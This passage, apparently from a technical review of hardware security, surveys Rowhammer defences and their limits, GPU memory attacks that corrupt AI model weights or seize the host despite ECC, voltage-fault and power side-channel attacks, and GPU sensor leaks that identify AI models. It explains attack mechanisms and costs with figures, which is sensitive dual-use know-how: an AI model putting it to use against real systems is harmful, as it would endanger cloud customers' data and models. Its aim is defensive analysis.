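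This approach cannot work at the lowest thresholds. Stopping a flip that takes half a millisecond would require a refresh window shorter than that. The roughly 8,200 refresh commands in a window take 410 nanoseconds each, or 3.4 milliseconds in total, so the chip could not finish in time even if it did nothing else.

### Refreshing only the rows at risk

Since DDR4, manufacturers have built a defence called Target Row Refresh (TRR) into memory chips. It tracks frequently activated rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. This takes far fewer refreshes than refreshing every row, but the chip has room to track only a few rows. In *GPUThor*, a study of attacks on graphics memory, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier attackers overwhelmed TRR by also activating many other rows, so that the tracker missed the ones causing the bit flips.

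Manufacturers do not publish how TRR works, so it is hard for customers to judge how well it protects them. In *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) report that an HBM2 stack uses a version of TRR the HBM2 standard does not mention. They first measured how long a row could hold its data without refresh. Then they activated the row next to it, sent a refresh command, and waited until the first row should have lost its data. Whenever the data survived, the chip must have refreshed the row without being told to. This happened once every 17 refresh commands.

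In the later study of six stacks, Olgun and colleagues worked out how the hidden defence in one stack chose rows. They then flipped bits with refresh at its normal rate. They concluded that designers of HBM2 systems cannot rely on this defence and probably need to add others.

Extra refreshes can also do some harm, because refreshing a row means activating it. If a defence keeps refreshing a row's neighbours, it slightly disturbs the rows beyond them.

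#### Choosing neighbours at random

The 2014 study proposed PARA, a defence that does not need to track anything. Every time the memory closes a row, it also refreshes one of the two neighbours with a small probability p. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no such refresh during N activations is

(1 − p/2)^N

With p = 0.001 and N = 139,000, this chance is about 6 × 10⁻³¹. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the extra refreshes slowed programs by only 0.2% on average. With N = 9,600, the chance rises to about 0.8%, and an attacker who kept trying would soon succeed. Restoring the original margin would require p to be about 14 times as high, which would increase the extra refreshes correspondingly.

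Kim, Patel and colleagues simulated how much PARA and four other defences slow programs. At a threshold of 4,800 activations per row, PARA slowed them by 8% on average. At a threshold of 128, lower than that of any chip in their study, even the best-performing defence slowed them by 80%.

#### Counting activations in DDR5

DDR5 introduced refresh management, in which the memory controller counts the activations in each bank. When the count reaches a limit, the controller pauses other work to give the chip time for extra refreshes. Because the count covers the whole bank, the chip still has to identify which rows are at risk, and a poor tracker can select the wrong ones.

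A 2024 revision of the DDR5 standard added per-row activation counting, which gives every row its own counter. When any counter reaches a set limit, the chip signals the controller to pause while it refreshes that row's neighbours. Activating many other rows therefore no longer hides a row that is activated often enough to disturb its neighbours. The counters take up extra space, and updating one at each activation takes extra time.

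Even an exact count protects the data only if the limit is low enough. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) used a simulation based on measurements of real modules to estimate the risk of setting the limit from a single test. In the worst simulated module, an error that ECC could not correct occurred about once every 14,200 hours, or 1.6 years. If the system fully protected each row after its first flip, for instance by using a much lower limit for that row, the interval grew to 18.4 million hours, or about 2,100 years. One error every 1.6 years might be tolerable in a single computer, but a data centre with 10,000 modules as bad as this one would have an error about every hour and a half.

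Counting also does not address the other two effects. To stop RowPress, a defence must account for how long each row stays open. Refreshing a few neighbours does not stop ColumnDisturb, because the affected rows may be hundreds of rows away. DDR5 allows a chip to refresh up to four rows on each side of an activated row in 560 nanoseconds. At that speed, refreshing all 3,072 rows would take about 215 microseconds, and programs would have to wait until it finished. Yüksel and colleagues propose identifying the vulnerable rows in advance and refreshing only those more often. They estimate that this avoids about 70% of the slowdown caused by refreshing every row more often.

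### What error correction can and cannot repair

ECC memory stores extra bits with the data to find and repair errors. The common kind corrects one flipped bit in a 64-bit word and detects two. In one module from the 2014 study, about 98% of the affected words had a single flip, which ECC would have repaired. But about 182,000 words had two flips, which ECC can detect but not correct, and 2,266 had three or four. With three or more flips, ECC may miss the error or change the wrong bit while trying to fix it.

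The results were worse in the HBM2 stack that Olgun and colleagues checked, where most affected words had more than one flip. In one test, about 975,000 of 18 million words had more than two. Some had as many as 16. The researchers considered a much stronger error-correcting code, but it would need three extra bits for every four bits of data.

DDR5 chips also have a simpler form of ECC built in, which corrects one flipped bit but may mishandle two. Yüksel and colleagues simulated such a code with 10,000 pairs of errors, and in 88.5% of cases the attempted correction flipped a third bit. Manufacturers keep their codes secret, so the figure for real chips could differ. ECC is most useful as a backup to other defences, since it repairs isolated flips and often alerts the operator to a problem.

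### From test boards to ordinary computers

Repeated access can still flip bits in some DDR5 systems, even with DDR5's shorter refresh window, built-in ECC and refresh management. Lin and colleagues cite two recent attacks that flipped bits in DDR5 modules despite the error correction. These attacks do not show how common vulnerable systems are.

Tests on bare memory chips cannot answer that question either, because an ordinary program has much less control over memory than a test board. In 2014, Kim and colleagues put one of their most vulnerable modules into four computers. On the test board, this type of module had between 7 and 10 million vulnerable cells. A program produced between 16,000 and 23,000 bit flips on the three computers with Intel processors and 59 on the one with an AMD processor. The AMD computer accessed memory about half as fast as the others, so the program could open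 each row fewer times between refreshes.

On newer machines, attackers must also work out how the processor assigns addresses to rows, which manufacturers often do not disclose, and then get past TRR and sometimes ECC. The share of computers on which a given attack works is therefore likely to be much lower than the share of chips that flip bits on a test board. But an attacker who already runs a program on a vulnerable machine may need only a few flips in the right place.

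## Bit flips in the memory of AI graphics processors

An AI model's weights are stored in the memory of the GPU that runs it and normally stay there unchanged while the model is in use. If a bit in a weight flips, every later calculation with that weight uses the wrong value. Most GPUs in workstations and gaming computers use GDDR, a fast kind of DRAM mounted around the processor. Before 2025, no one had publicly shown that a program running on such a GPU could flip bits in its GDDR memory.

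### What one flip does to a weight

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. One bit gives the sign s, five give the exponent e, and ten give the fraction f. For ordinary values, the weight is

w = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits changes the exponent to 11110, or 30, and the weight to 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Other flips change the weight much less. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, flipping the last exponent bit gives 1, and flipping the last fraction bit gives about 0.5005.

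The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network, so only a flip from 0 to 1 can do this kind of damage. A layer adds up many products of weights and inputs, and one product tens of thousands of times too large outweighs the rest of the sum. The error then spreads to every later layer. The sum may also exceed 65,504, the largest number the format can hold, and the results then become infinite or meaningless.

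The damage from a bit flip depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If a model stores its weights as 8-bit integers, one flip can change a weight by at most half the range of possible values.

### The first flips in graphics memory

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tested an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. With ECC switched off, they produced eight bit flips in the four banks they tested, at least one in each. Graphics memory seemed harder to attack than ordinary memory. A GPU waits about four times as long as a CPU for data from memory, and they found that this card refreshed every row about every 22 milliseconds, which leaves less time to disturb a row.

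The researchers used the flips against five image-recognition networks, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50. A single flip in a top exponent bit lowered accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. These drops are about as large as the networks' normal accuracy, so the damaged versions were almost always wrong.

With so few flips, an attacker cannot rely on chance to hit the right place. In the GPUHammer attack, the attacker first finds the vulnerable cells in their own program's memory, then gets the victim's weights placed there. Both programs must use the same card, as when a cloud company lets customers take turns on it. The victim would probably notice if a model suddenly got everything wrong, and could repair it by reloading the weights from disk. Targeted flips can also change a language model's behaviour.

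### From the GPU to the whole computer

Three more attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, became public in April 2026. Each let an ordinary program running on the GPU take control of the host computer, the machine in which the card is installed.

Some attacks corrupt page tables instead of a model's weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, which keeps programs out of each other's data. GPUs store their page tables in the same graphics memory as other data. A bit flip in a page table can make one of the attacker's addresses point to memory that the attacker should not be able to reach. If the attacker can then change the table itself, they can read and write all of the GPU's memory.

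A GPU can also read and write the host's main memory directly, so the attack can spread beyond the card. Many computers have an IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory each device may use. Wan, Guo and colleagues report in *GeForge* that a single flip was enough to control the GPU's memory, but they reached the host's memory only with the IOMMU off. GDDRHammer had the same limitation. Computers commonly run with the IOMMU off because the Ubuntu operating system often leaves it off by default.

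*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes over the host even with the IOMMU on. The driver, the host software that manages the GPU, has to share some memory with it, so the IOMMU lets the GPU write there. The researchers corrupted data that the driver trusted and gained administrator control of the computer. The attack works even on a single-user machine, where someone might run an untrusted program without expecting it to escape the GPU.

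GPUBreach also demonstrated attacks that stay within the GPU. The researchers read secret encryption keys and a language model's weights directly from GPU memory. They also changed one instruction in Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero. This would be harder to trace than GPUHammer's damage, because the weights remain correct and the fault affects any model that uses the altered code.

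The attacks differed widely in how many bits they flipped. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams' website, gives GDDRHammer an average of roughly 130 flips per bank, about 64 times GPUHammer's. The later GPUThor paper gives 94.8 per bank for GDDRHammer on the A6000. The two averages may cover different sets of cards, since the GDDRHammer team tested 25. GeForge produced only 2.2 flips per bank on the A6000. It also produced more than 1,100 flips on an RTX 3060, a common gaming card, so the problem is not confined to workstations.

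| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000, ECC off | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Accuracy of neural networks ruined |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Control of the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on |

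The first four attacks failed against ECC because it corrected their isolated flips. But many owners leave ECC off. On GDDR cards, it takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach researchers found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* notes that some cards do not offer it.

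### One, two and three flips under ECC

A very simple code shows what ECC can and cannot do. Suppose that the memory stores every bit as four copies, so a correct block is either 0000 or 1111. When the memory reads a block, it changes it to the nearest correct one:

| Flips in 0000 | Block as read | What ECC does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000 |
| Two | 0011 | Detects an error but cannot tell whether the block was 0000 or 1111 |
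| Three | 0111 | "Corrects" the block to 1111, which is wrong |

After three flips, the code reports a successful repair, and the program continues with the wrong value. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

Real ECC uses far fewer extra bits but has the same weakness. Nvidia does not publish its method, but in the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues inferred from errors on an A6000 that one extra byte protects each block of 16 bytes. That may not be exactly right, because a code needs nine extra bits to correct any one flipped bit and detect any two in 128 bits, and a byte has only eight. The actual scheme may miss some double flips or combine the extra bytes of two blocks.

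### GPUThor

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues published an attack that flips so many bits that some blocks contain two or three flips. They tested four banks on each of four Nvidia workstation cards with ECC off and found between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. These rates come close to those of the strongest attacks on ordinary DDR4 memory, which have produced up to 550,000.

If flips land at random, a simple formula predicts how often two of them will share a block:

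D ≈ n² / (2N)

Here D is the expected number of blocks with two flips, n is the number of flips per gigabyte, and N is the number of blocks per gigabyte, about 67 million. With GPUHammer's 16 flips per gigabyte, the chance of finding even one such block on the whole A6000 would be about 1 in 11,000. But D grows with the square of n, so ten times as many flips give a hundred times as many double flips. For GPUThor, the formula comes close to what the researchers found:

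| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Memory in four banks | Blocks with two flips: expected | Blocks with two flips: found | Blocks with three flips: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | ¼ GB | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | ¼ GB | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | ¼ GB | 266 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | ½ GB | 49 | 53 | 0 |

The 387 double flips and two triple flips can therefore be explained without a special weakness in ECC. ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they caused so few flips, and it no longer protected the same memory against a stronger attack that caused more.

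The researchers then switched on ECC, but only on the A6000, because the other three cards belonged to a cloud company that did not let customers turn it on. In four banks of the A6000, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) mistakenly presents the 387 double and two triple flips as results with ECC on.

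#### Crashes

Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. On the A6000, the attack caused about one such error an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that an A5000 would crash about every 20 minutes. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, an A6000 under constant attack would be out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

The errors can also make a working graphics card look defective. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the affected row with a spare, but each bank has only eight spares. At the ninth such error in one bank, the card reports a failure that qualifies it for return to Nvidia. The researchers triggered this failure report within 18 hours, and they warn that dishonest owners could use the attack to get free replacements.

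#### Control of the host

GPUThor also gave the researchers control of the host with ECC on. When ECC detects an error it can't correct, the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops, and a program can still use the corrupted data during that time. ECC's attempted repair can also make the corruption worse. The affected data ended up with 2 to 13 wrong bits, about 5 on average.

Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions suitable for a takeover and gave the researchers administrator control when the IOMMU was off. The single silent corruption was more dangerous because nothing crashed and the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. However, that result comes from one error on one card. The attack needed about four days of preparation on the A6000 to find suitable errors without using up the spare rows. The takeover then took less than two minutes.

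The attack is much quicker with ECC off. A takeover using GPUHammer's method to produce the flips took about 22 hours on the A6000 and 7 minutes on the A5000, including the search for suitable flips. With GPUThor, it took 36 to 72 seconds on each of the four cards.

### Nvidia's advice

Nvidia published its first notice on 9 July 2025, according to a Register report reposted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. It recommended turning on system-level ECC, which protects data throughout the card's memory. Although the researchers had attacked only one model, Nvidia suggested that several generations of GPU might be vulnerable, including Hopper and Blackwell, which many AI data centres use. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* adds that Hopper and Blackwell cards with ECC inside the memory chips use it automatically.

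Enabling ECC was good advice against GPUHammer, and it would also have stopped the three attacks of April 2026. But by then the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams were calling ECC a temporary solution, because earlier researchers had defeated it in ordinary computer memory.

Lin and colleagues told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and the company issued a new notice on 21 August. OSG (2026), a network that pools computers for scientific research, summarized the notice for its members. Nvidia now recommends using ECC together with an IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share a GPU. It also recommends data-centre products where security matters more. OSG warns against treating ECC as a complete defence and says that updating the driver does not fully solve the problem.

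An IOMMU is still worth turning on because it blocks the takeovers that use detected errors. But it does not protect the GPU's own memory, and both GPUBreach and the silent corruption in the GPUThor tests bypassed it. On a shared card, an attacker could still read another customer's data or damage their model without reaching the host.

Monitoring can reveal a GPUThor attack because it causes thousands of corrected errors. But Lin and colleagues found that the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then almost stops counting. The GPU also replaces memory rows only after errors it cannot correct, so silent corruption does not trigger a replacement. An operator would do better to react to a sudden rise in corrected errors than to wait for a crash.

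The lasting remedies are mostly changes to hardware. Lin and colleagues suggest stronger error correction or counting activations, as newer DDR5 memory allows. Stronger correction would use more memory or slow the card further. For cards already in use, the simplest protection is to give each card to one customer and run only trusted programs on it. The Next Web notes that this makes rented computing more expensive. It also reports that the GPUThor team will publish its code on 15 November 2026.

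### What the results mean for data-centre processors

Lin and colleagues saw no flips on any of the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tested. These included the L4 and L40, which are data-centre cards with GDDR6, and the RTX 4090, which has GDDR6X. The only HBM card was the A30, which uses the older HBM2. They tested no cards with GDDR7.

Two cards from the same generation as the vulnerable ones, the A10 and the mobile RTX 3080, also showed no flips. The A10 has GDDR6 memory and the same type of processor chip as the A6000. A card's generation and memory type are therefore not enough to tell whether this attack will work on it.

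These results show that GPUThor in its current form does not work on every GPU, and it would probably fail on an A30. The results are weaker evidence that the memory itself is safe. The researchers designed the attack around the defence built into one kind of GDDR6, and they say that the other cards may have different defences that require a more sophisticated attack. Some of these cards may also not be vulnerable at all, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

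The tests also covered only 1 gigabyte on each card, so finding no flips does not rule out a low rate. If flips were scattered evenly, the result would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to 3 flips per gigabyte, or about 70 on an A30, which has 24 gigabytes. ECC would correct almost all of them, so they alone would not make the card easy to attack.

HBM could still be vulnerable to a better attack. The HBM2 tests in the last section flipped bits in every row examined, so the cells are not immune, although a program on a GPU would also have to work around refresh and the chip's other defences. Results can also change quickly. On the A6000, researchers found about 2 flips per bank in 2025 and more than 14,000 in 2026.

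Data-centre processors have some extra protection. The H100's HBM3 has ECC inside the memory, which the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams expect to hide isolated flips. From the A100 onwards, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so a crash need not affect other users, but this would not stop silent corruption. Lin and colleagues say that a triple flip could still lead to a takeover on such a GPU. The Next Web, citing BleepingComputer, reports this as a possible threat to the A100. But nobody has yet shown that a program can cause a triple flip in an A100, and according to the GPUBreach paper, no Rowhammer attack was known on any server GPU with HBM.

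Researchers could test the memory chips more directly by controlling them without a GPU in between, as they have done with DDR4 and HBM2. This would show how many activations the cells can withstand and how much of the protection comes from the defences around them. According to the GPUHammer paper, nobody had studied GDDR6 or the newer versions of HBM in this way by 2025, because no open test equipment existed for them.

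## Disturbance and sensing through shared power and silicon

Rowhammer flips bits through the electrical coupling between neighbouring memory rows. Larger parts of a computer also affect each other, because they share a power supply, a clock, a cooling system or a piece of silicon. When one circuit is heavily used, its neighbours may get a slightly lower voltage, a slower clock or a higher temperature. A program can exploit this to corrupt another program's calculation or to find out what that program is doing.

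### How a busy circuit affects its neighbours

A voltage regulator supplies many circuits through the same wiring, which has some resistance R and some inductance L, a tendency to oppose changes in current. When the circuits draw a current I, the voltage that reaches them drops by

ΔV = R·I + L·(dI/dt)

A current of 100 amperes flowing through half a milliohm of resistance lowers the supply voltage by 50 millivolts. If the current jumps by 50 amperes in 10 nanoseconds, an inductance of 10 picohenries briefly lowers the voltage by another 50 millivolts. Engineers call this voltage droop. On a chip that runs at 1 volt, the two drops add up to a tenth of the supply.

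A lower voltage makes transistors switch more slowly. This matters because every step of a calculation has to finish within one clock cycle. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, write the condition as

T_clk ≥ T_FF + T_max_path + T_setup + K

Here T_clk is the length of a clock cycle, T_FF is the time a storage element needs to pass on its value, and T_max_path is the longest time a signal takes to cross the logic to the next storage element. T_setup is the time the signal must hold steady there before the clock ticks, and K is a constant for the chip. At 2.65 gigahertz, the top speed of the tested phone, a cycle lasts 377 picoseconds. If the voltage is too low or the clock too fast, the signal arrives late, the storage element keeps its old value, and the result contains a wrong bit.

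Manufacturers leave a safety margin so that ordinary droop does not cause errors. But a fixed margin wastes energy, because the power a chip uses for switching is roughly

P = α·C·V²·F

where α is the share of its wires that switch in each cycle, C their capacitance, V the voltage and F the clock frequency. Most processors therefore lower both voltage and frequency when they have little to do. They also slow down when they approach a limit on power or temperature, which can delay every program that uses the same clock.

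### Making a protected calculation fail

The operating system decides how fast the processor should run, so designers let software control the voltage and frequency. Tang and colleagues found that software on a Nexus 6 phone could push both beyond the manufacturer's limits. They used this to attack TrustZone, a protected mode of ARM processors that keeps keys and sensitive code out of the operating system's reach. TrustZone shares its cores and regulators with the rest of the system. By causing errors at the right moments, they extracted an encryption key from it. They also made it accept a program they had signed themselves, which took 65 attempts on average.

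The CLKSCREW attack requires control of the operating system. An attacker with that control would not need it against an ordinary program, but TrustZone is supposed to withstand such an attacker.

*Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar attack to Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX lets a program create an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system cannot read. SGX checks enclave memory for tampering, so a Rowhammer flip there only halts the computer. Plundervolt avoids that check by lowering the voltage to cause errors inside the processor. Multiplications were among the easiest operations to disrupt, probably because their signals have to pass through more logic. The change from working to failing was abrupt. On one processor, a particular multiplication that failed about once in a billion tries failed about 2,000 times as often when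 the voltage was lowered by another 16 millivolts.

One error can be enough to reveal a key. In RSA, a common method for signing messages, the public key contains a number n, which is the product of two secret primes. To save time, many programs calculate a signature separately for each prime and then combine the results. If only one of these calculations goes wrong, the correct signature y and the faulty one y′ differ by a multiple of the other prime, q, so

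q = gcd(y − y′, n)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With n = 77, a correct signature of 38 and a faulty one of 60, the difference is 22, and its greatest common divisor with 77 is 11. Dividing 77 by 11 gives the other prime, 7. Murdock and colleagues recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key from one faulty signature, and a 128-bit key for AES, the most widely used encryption standard, within minutes.

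They also attacked code unrelated to encryption. Programs multiply numbers to calculate where data belongs in memory. In a demonstration, a wrong product caused an enclave to write secret data to an address outside itself, although its code contained no bug.

Two other teams reported the same flaw to Intel within three months. One of them, in *V0LTpwn* (2019), lowered the voltage while keeping the other half of a shared core busy, which added heat and competition for resources. A neighbour's workload can therefore help cause errors, but in all these attacks the software had already removed the safety margin, so they do not show that a busy neighbour can cause errors at normal settings. Because HBM stacks its memory layers, heavy use of one channel might also flip bits in another, but Olgun and colleagues left testing this to future work.

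#### What the fixes did

Intel (2019) rated the Plundervolt flaw 7.9 out of 10 for severity and listed five generations of Core processors and several Xeon families as affected. Intel's update can disable software control of voltage, and a remote customer can verify that it is disabled before sending data to an enclave. Tom's Hardware's *Plundervolt* reports that people who use SGX can no longer use software to speed up their processors or run their laptops at a lower voltage.

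Murdock and colleagues called the update an ad hoc fix, because the processor still requests its voltage from the circuit board over a connection that appears to have no authentication. *PMFault* (2023) reports that other researchers attached two wires to that connection and lowered the voltage despite the update. *PMFault*'s own attack causes errors in server processors, or permanently disables them, through the interfaces that administrators use to manage the board.

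### Reading another program's power use

An attacker who cannot change the voltage may still be able to measure power. Intel processors track their own energy use to stay within limits, and Linux used to let any program read the results. In *PLATYPUS* (2020), Lipp, Kogler and colleagues showed that these readings could reveal secrets.

The fastest readings changed every 50 microseconds. A 4-gigahertz processor completes 200,000 cycles in that time, so a single reading reveals almost nothing about one instruction. The researchers therefore repeated each instruction thousands of times. On a desktop processor, loading a value from memory used about 0.125 nanojoules, compared with 0.113 for producing a random number. Energy use also varied with the number of 1s in the data, because different values make different numbers of wires switch.

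| What the researchers recovered | Control of the operating system | Time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA key from an enclave | Needed | 100 minutes |
| AES key from an enclave or the Linux kernel | Not needed | 26 hours on a quiet system, 277 under realistic conditions |
| Location of the Linux kernel in memory | Not needed | 20 seconds |

The RSA attack was faster because an attacker who controls the operating system can make an enclave repeat a single instruction as often as they like. Two cooperating programs could also use power readings as a covert channel, which needs no antenna and carries 18.7 bits a second. Sending a 4,096-bit key this way would take less than four minutes.

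Linux now restricts the readings to administrators. Intel also changed the figures its processors report while SGX is enabled, so that runs of the same instruction with different data are harder to tell apart. An attacker who controls the operating system can still read the altered figures. Lipp and colleagues also warn that other sources, such as a laptop's battery monitor, might serve the same purpose, though less precisely.

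#### Hertzbleed

Restricting the readings does not hide power use completely, because power use can affect a program's speed. *Hertzbleed*, by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, exploited this in 2022. When a processor is at its power limit, data that makes more wires switch forces it to run more slowly. If voltage rises roughly in proportion to frequency, then switching power P ∝ α·F³, where α is the amount of switching per cycle and F is the frequency. With P fixed at the limit, F is proportional to α^(−1/3), so 1% more switching lowers the frequency by about 0.3%. A one-second task then takes about 3 milliseconds longer, which an attacker can measure over a network without running any program on the machine.

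The researchers used this to extract a complete key from SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers. Programmers had written the software to take the same number of steps whatever the key, which is the standard defence against timing attacks. But for certain messages, a single bit of the key determined whether the software ran thousands of high-power or low-power operations. Few programs are likely to let one secret bit affect power use so much. Mathematicians broke SIKE by other means later that summer.

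*Hertzbleed Attack*, the researchers' website, cites Intel's statement that the underlying effect occurs in all its processors and AMD's statement that it occurs in several of its desktop, mobile and server processors. Turning off the processor's boost mode would slow it considerably and might not help. Intel told BleepingComputer that a processor slows down when it reaches power and current limits, whether boost is on or off, and advised developers to change their encryption software instead.

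### Identifying AI models from a GPU's sensors

Nvidia GPUs also report their power use and temperature to ordinary users. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used these readings to identify transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Unlike the radio attacks on AI models described earlier, this attack needs no receiver.

The first experiments ran translation models on a laptop GPU. Each model had an encoder, which reads the whole sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one word at a time. In the smallest model, power rose to 6 watts during encoding, then climbed in steps to 20 watts as the decoder worked through a growing piece of text. Models with more layers produced more steps. An older type of image-recognition network drew a steady 27.5 watts, with no visible trace of its layers.

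The main tests used an A40, a data-centre GPU. The researchers recorded power and temperature about seven times a second for two minutes while a model ran continuously, and trained a small neural network on 80 of the 100 recordings from each model. The network identified the model's family correctly 89% of the time on average for eight published language models and about 85% of the time for eight vision models. Within some families, it also identified the number of layers or of attention heads (parallel units inside a layer) with 100% accuracy.

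These percentages are less impressive because the classifier only had to choose from a short list. Four of the eight language models belonged to one family, T5, so always answering "T5" would be right half the time. For the 100% result in Meta's family, the classifier only had to tell two models apart. The test shows that an attacker can recognise a model they have already recorded, but not that they can work out an unfamiliar design.

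Running other work on the GPU at the same time hardly reduced accuracy. This matters because the researchers envisage a cloud company that divides a GPU between customers. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU system gives each customer separate memory and processing units, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole card. The A40 used in the tests does not support that system, so the tests only approximate this situation. The researchers also let the GPU cool to 28 °C before each recording, although they argue that an attacker watching a continuously running model would not need to.

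Knowing the architecture made other attacks easier. Altered images designed using similar vision models fooled the original models about 93% of the time. But as with TPUXtract, the leak matters mainly when a company has kept the architecture secret. The largest models in these tests had only about 3 billion weights.

### Using bit flips as a sensor

A program may still be able to estimate power and temperature from memory errors even if an operator blocks all direct readings of them. Cohen, Tharayil and colleagues (2022) found in *HammerScope* that the number of bits Rowhammer flips depends on how much power the memory is drawing. A program can hammer its own memory, count the flips and infer how busy the memory is with other programs' work. The researchers used this to find the kernel's location, identify websites a user visited and, in combination with another attack, read data from the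 kernel.

*SpyHammer* (Orosa, Rührmair and colleagues, 2022) used bit flips to estimate the temperature of memory modules. Some cells flip only at particular temperatures, and the total error rate changes steadily as a module warms up. Across 12 modules from four manufacturers, the estimate was within 2.5 °C of the true temperature in 90% of cases. The original Rowhammer study had found that temperature made little difference to the number of errors, but even a small change is useful to someone who knows how a module's errors vary with temperature. The tests took place in a controlled environment, and both methods work only on memory where the program can cause flips.

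### When a chip broadcasts its own noise

Many small wireless devices combine a processor and a radio transmitter on one chip. The processor's electrical noise can reach the radio circuits through the shared silicon and power supply. The transmitter then mixes this noise with its own signal, amplifies it and sends it out through the antenna.

Camurati, Poeplau and colleagues (2018) called this effect *Screaming Channels*. They recovered an AES key from a Bluetooth chip 10 metres away, in a chamber that absorbs reflections and keeps out interference. Normally, an attacker has to hold a probe close to such a chip to get a usable signal. In *Understanding Screaming Channels* (2020), Camurati, Francillon and Standaert recovered a key from 15 metres away in an ordinary office. They needed 5,000 recordings, each averaged over 1,000 encryptions, and then a search through up to 8.4 million possible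 keys.

Server processors and GPUs do not usually have a radio transmitter on the same chip, so the danger is mainly to devices such as wireless sensors, keyboards and locks. These devices can reduce the risk by not transmitting while they use a cryptographic key, although this delays their messages.

### Why sharing hardware weakens separation

Cloud companies separate customers with virtual machines, enclaves and partitions, which control the data each program can reach but don't give it its own power supply or cooling. If two customers share a board, one may be able to learn about the other from a sensor already on the board, whereas an outside eavesdropper needs a receiver and has to cope with distance and interference. Putting customers on separate machines removes the shared sensors, regulators and memory chips.

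Computers on separate boards may still share the building's electricity. Lipp and colleagues mention two earlier covert channels that used current and voltage in the power lines, but both required the attacker to connect measuring equipment. Sharing a board is riskier because an attacker may need only software.

The added risk depends on what the other program is allowed to do. CLKSCREW and Plundervolt need control of the physical machine's operating system, which cloud customers seldom have. The cloud company has that control, so these attacks matter most to customers who use enclaves because they do not want to trust the company. Energon and the original PLATYPUS attack on AES keys needed no special rights, but operators can block access to the sensor readings they used.

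### Defences and their cost

Restricting sensors to administrators is easy, but users lose information that helps them save energy and diagnose faults. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest showing customers only how busy the GPU is and how much memory it uses, and warning them if it gets too hot. Nvidia told the researchers that operators should disable these readings for more sensitive uses, such as partitioned GPUs, and that it was still considering how much information it could safely provide.

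Less frequent readings would mainly slow down attacks that need a lot of data. If the 26-hour attack on AES keys needed the same number of readings at a thousandth of the rate, it would take about three years. The real delay would probably be shorter, because each reading would average over a longer period and contain less noise. Seven readings a second were enough for Energon, so hiding a model's overall power use would require much coarser readings. Chaudhuri and colleagues also propose switching at random between versions of a model that behave alike but have different structures, which requires preparing and storing several versions.

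Enclaves need stronger measures because the attacker may be the administrator. Lipp and colleagues propose removing the energy readings altogether, but this would stop software that manages temperature from working.

Fixed limits in the voltage and frequency regulators would stop attacks like CLKSCREW, but Tang and colleagues explain that these limits are hard to set. Manufacturers learn a chip's safe limits only by testing it after production, and the limits can differ even between chips from the same wafer. Different products can also use the same regulator, as the Nexus 6 and Galaxy Note 4 did.

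A separate regulator for protected code would keep the operating system from changing that code's voltage. However, protected and ordinary code take turns on the same core, so the hardware would have to switch regulators each time the core moved between them. The protected side would also need its own power-management software, which would make it slower and more complex.

Some smart cards catch errors by running the same code on two processors and comparing the results. Murdock and colleagues consider this far too expensive for general-purpose processors because it would double the size of every core. Running the code twice would also not hide its power use from another program.

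## What distance, shielding and filtering stop

An eavesdropper outside a building can use only the signals that travel that far through the walls or along cables. Metal walls can stop almost all the radio signals that memory gives off, but they are much less effective against the slowly changing magnetic fields around a computer's power cables.

### How metal blocks a field

Engineers measure how well an enclosure works by its shielding effectiveness:

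SE = 20 log₁₀(E₁/E₂)

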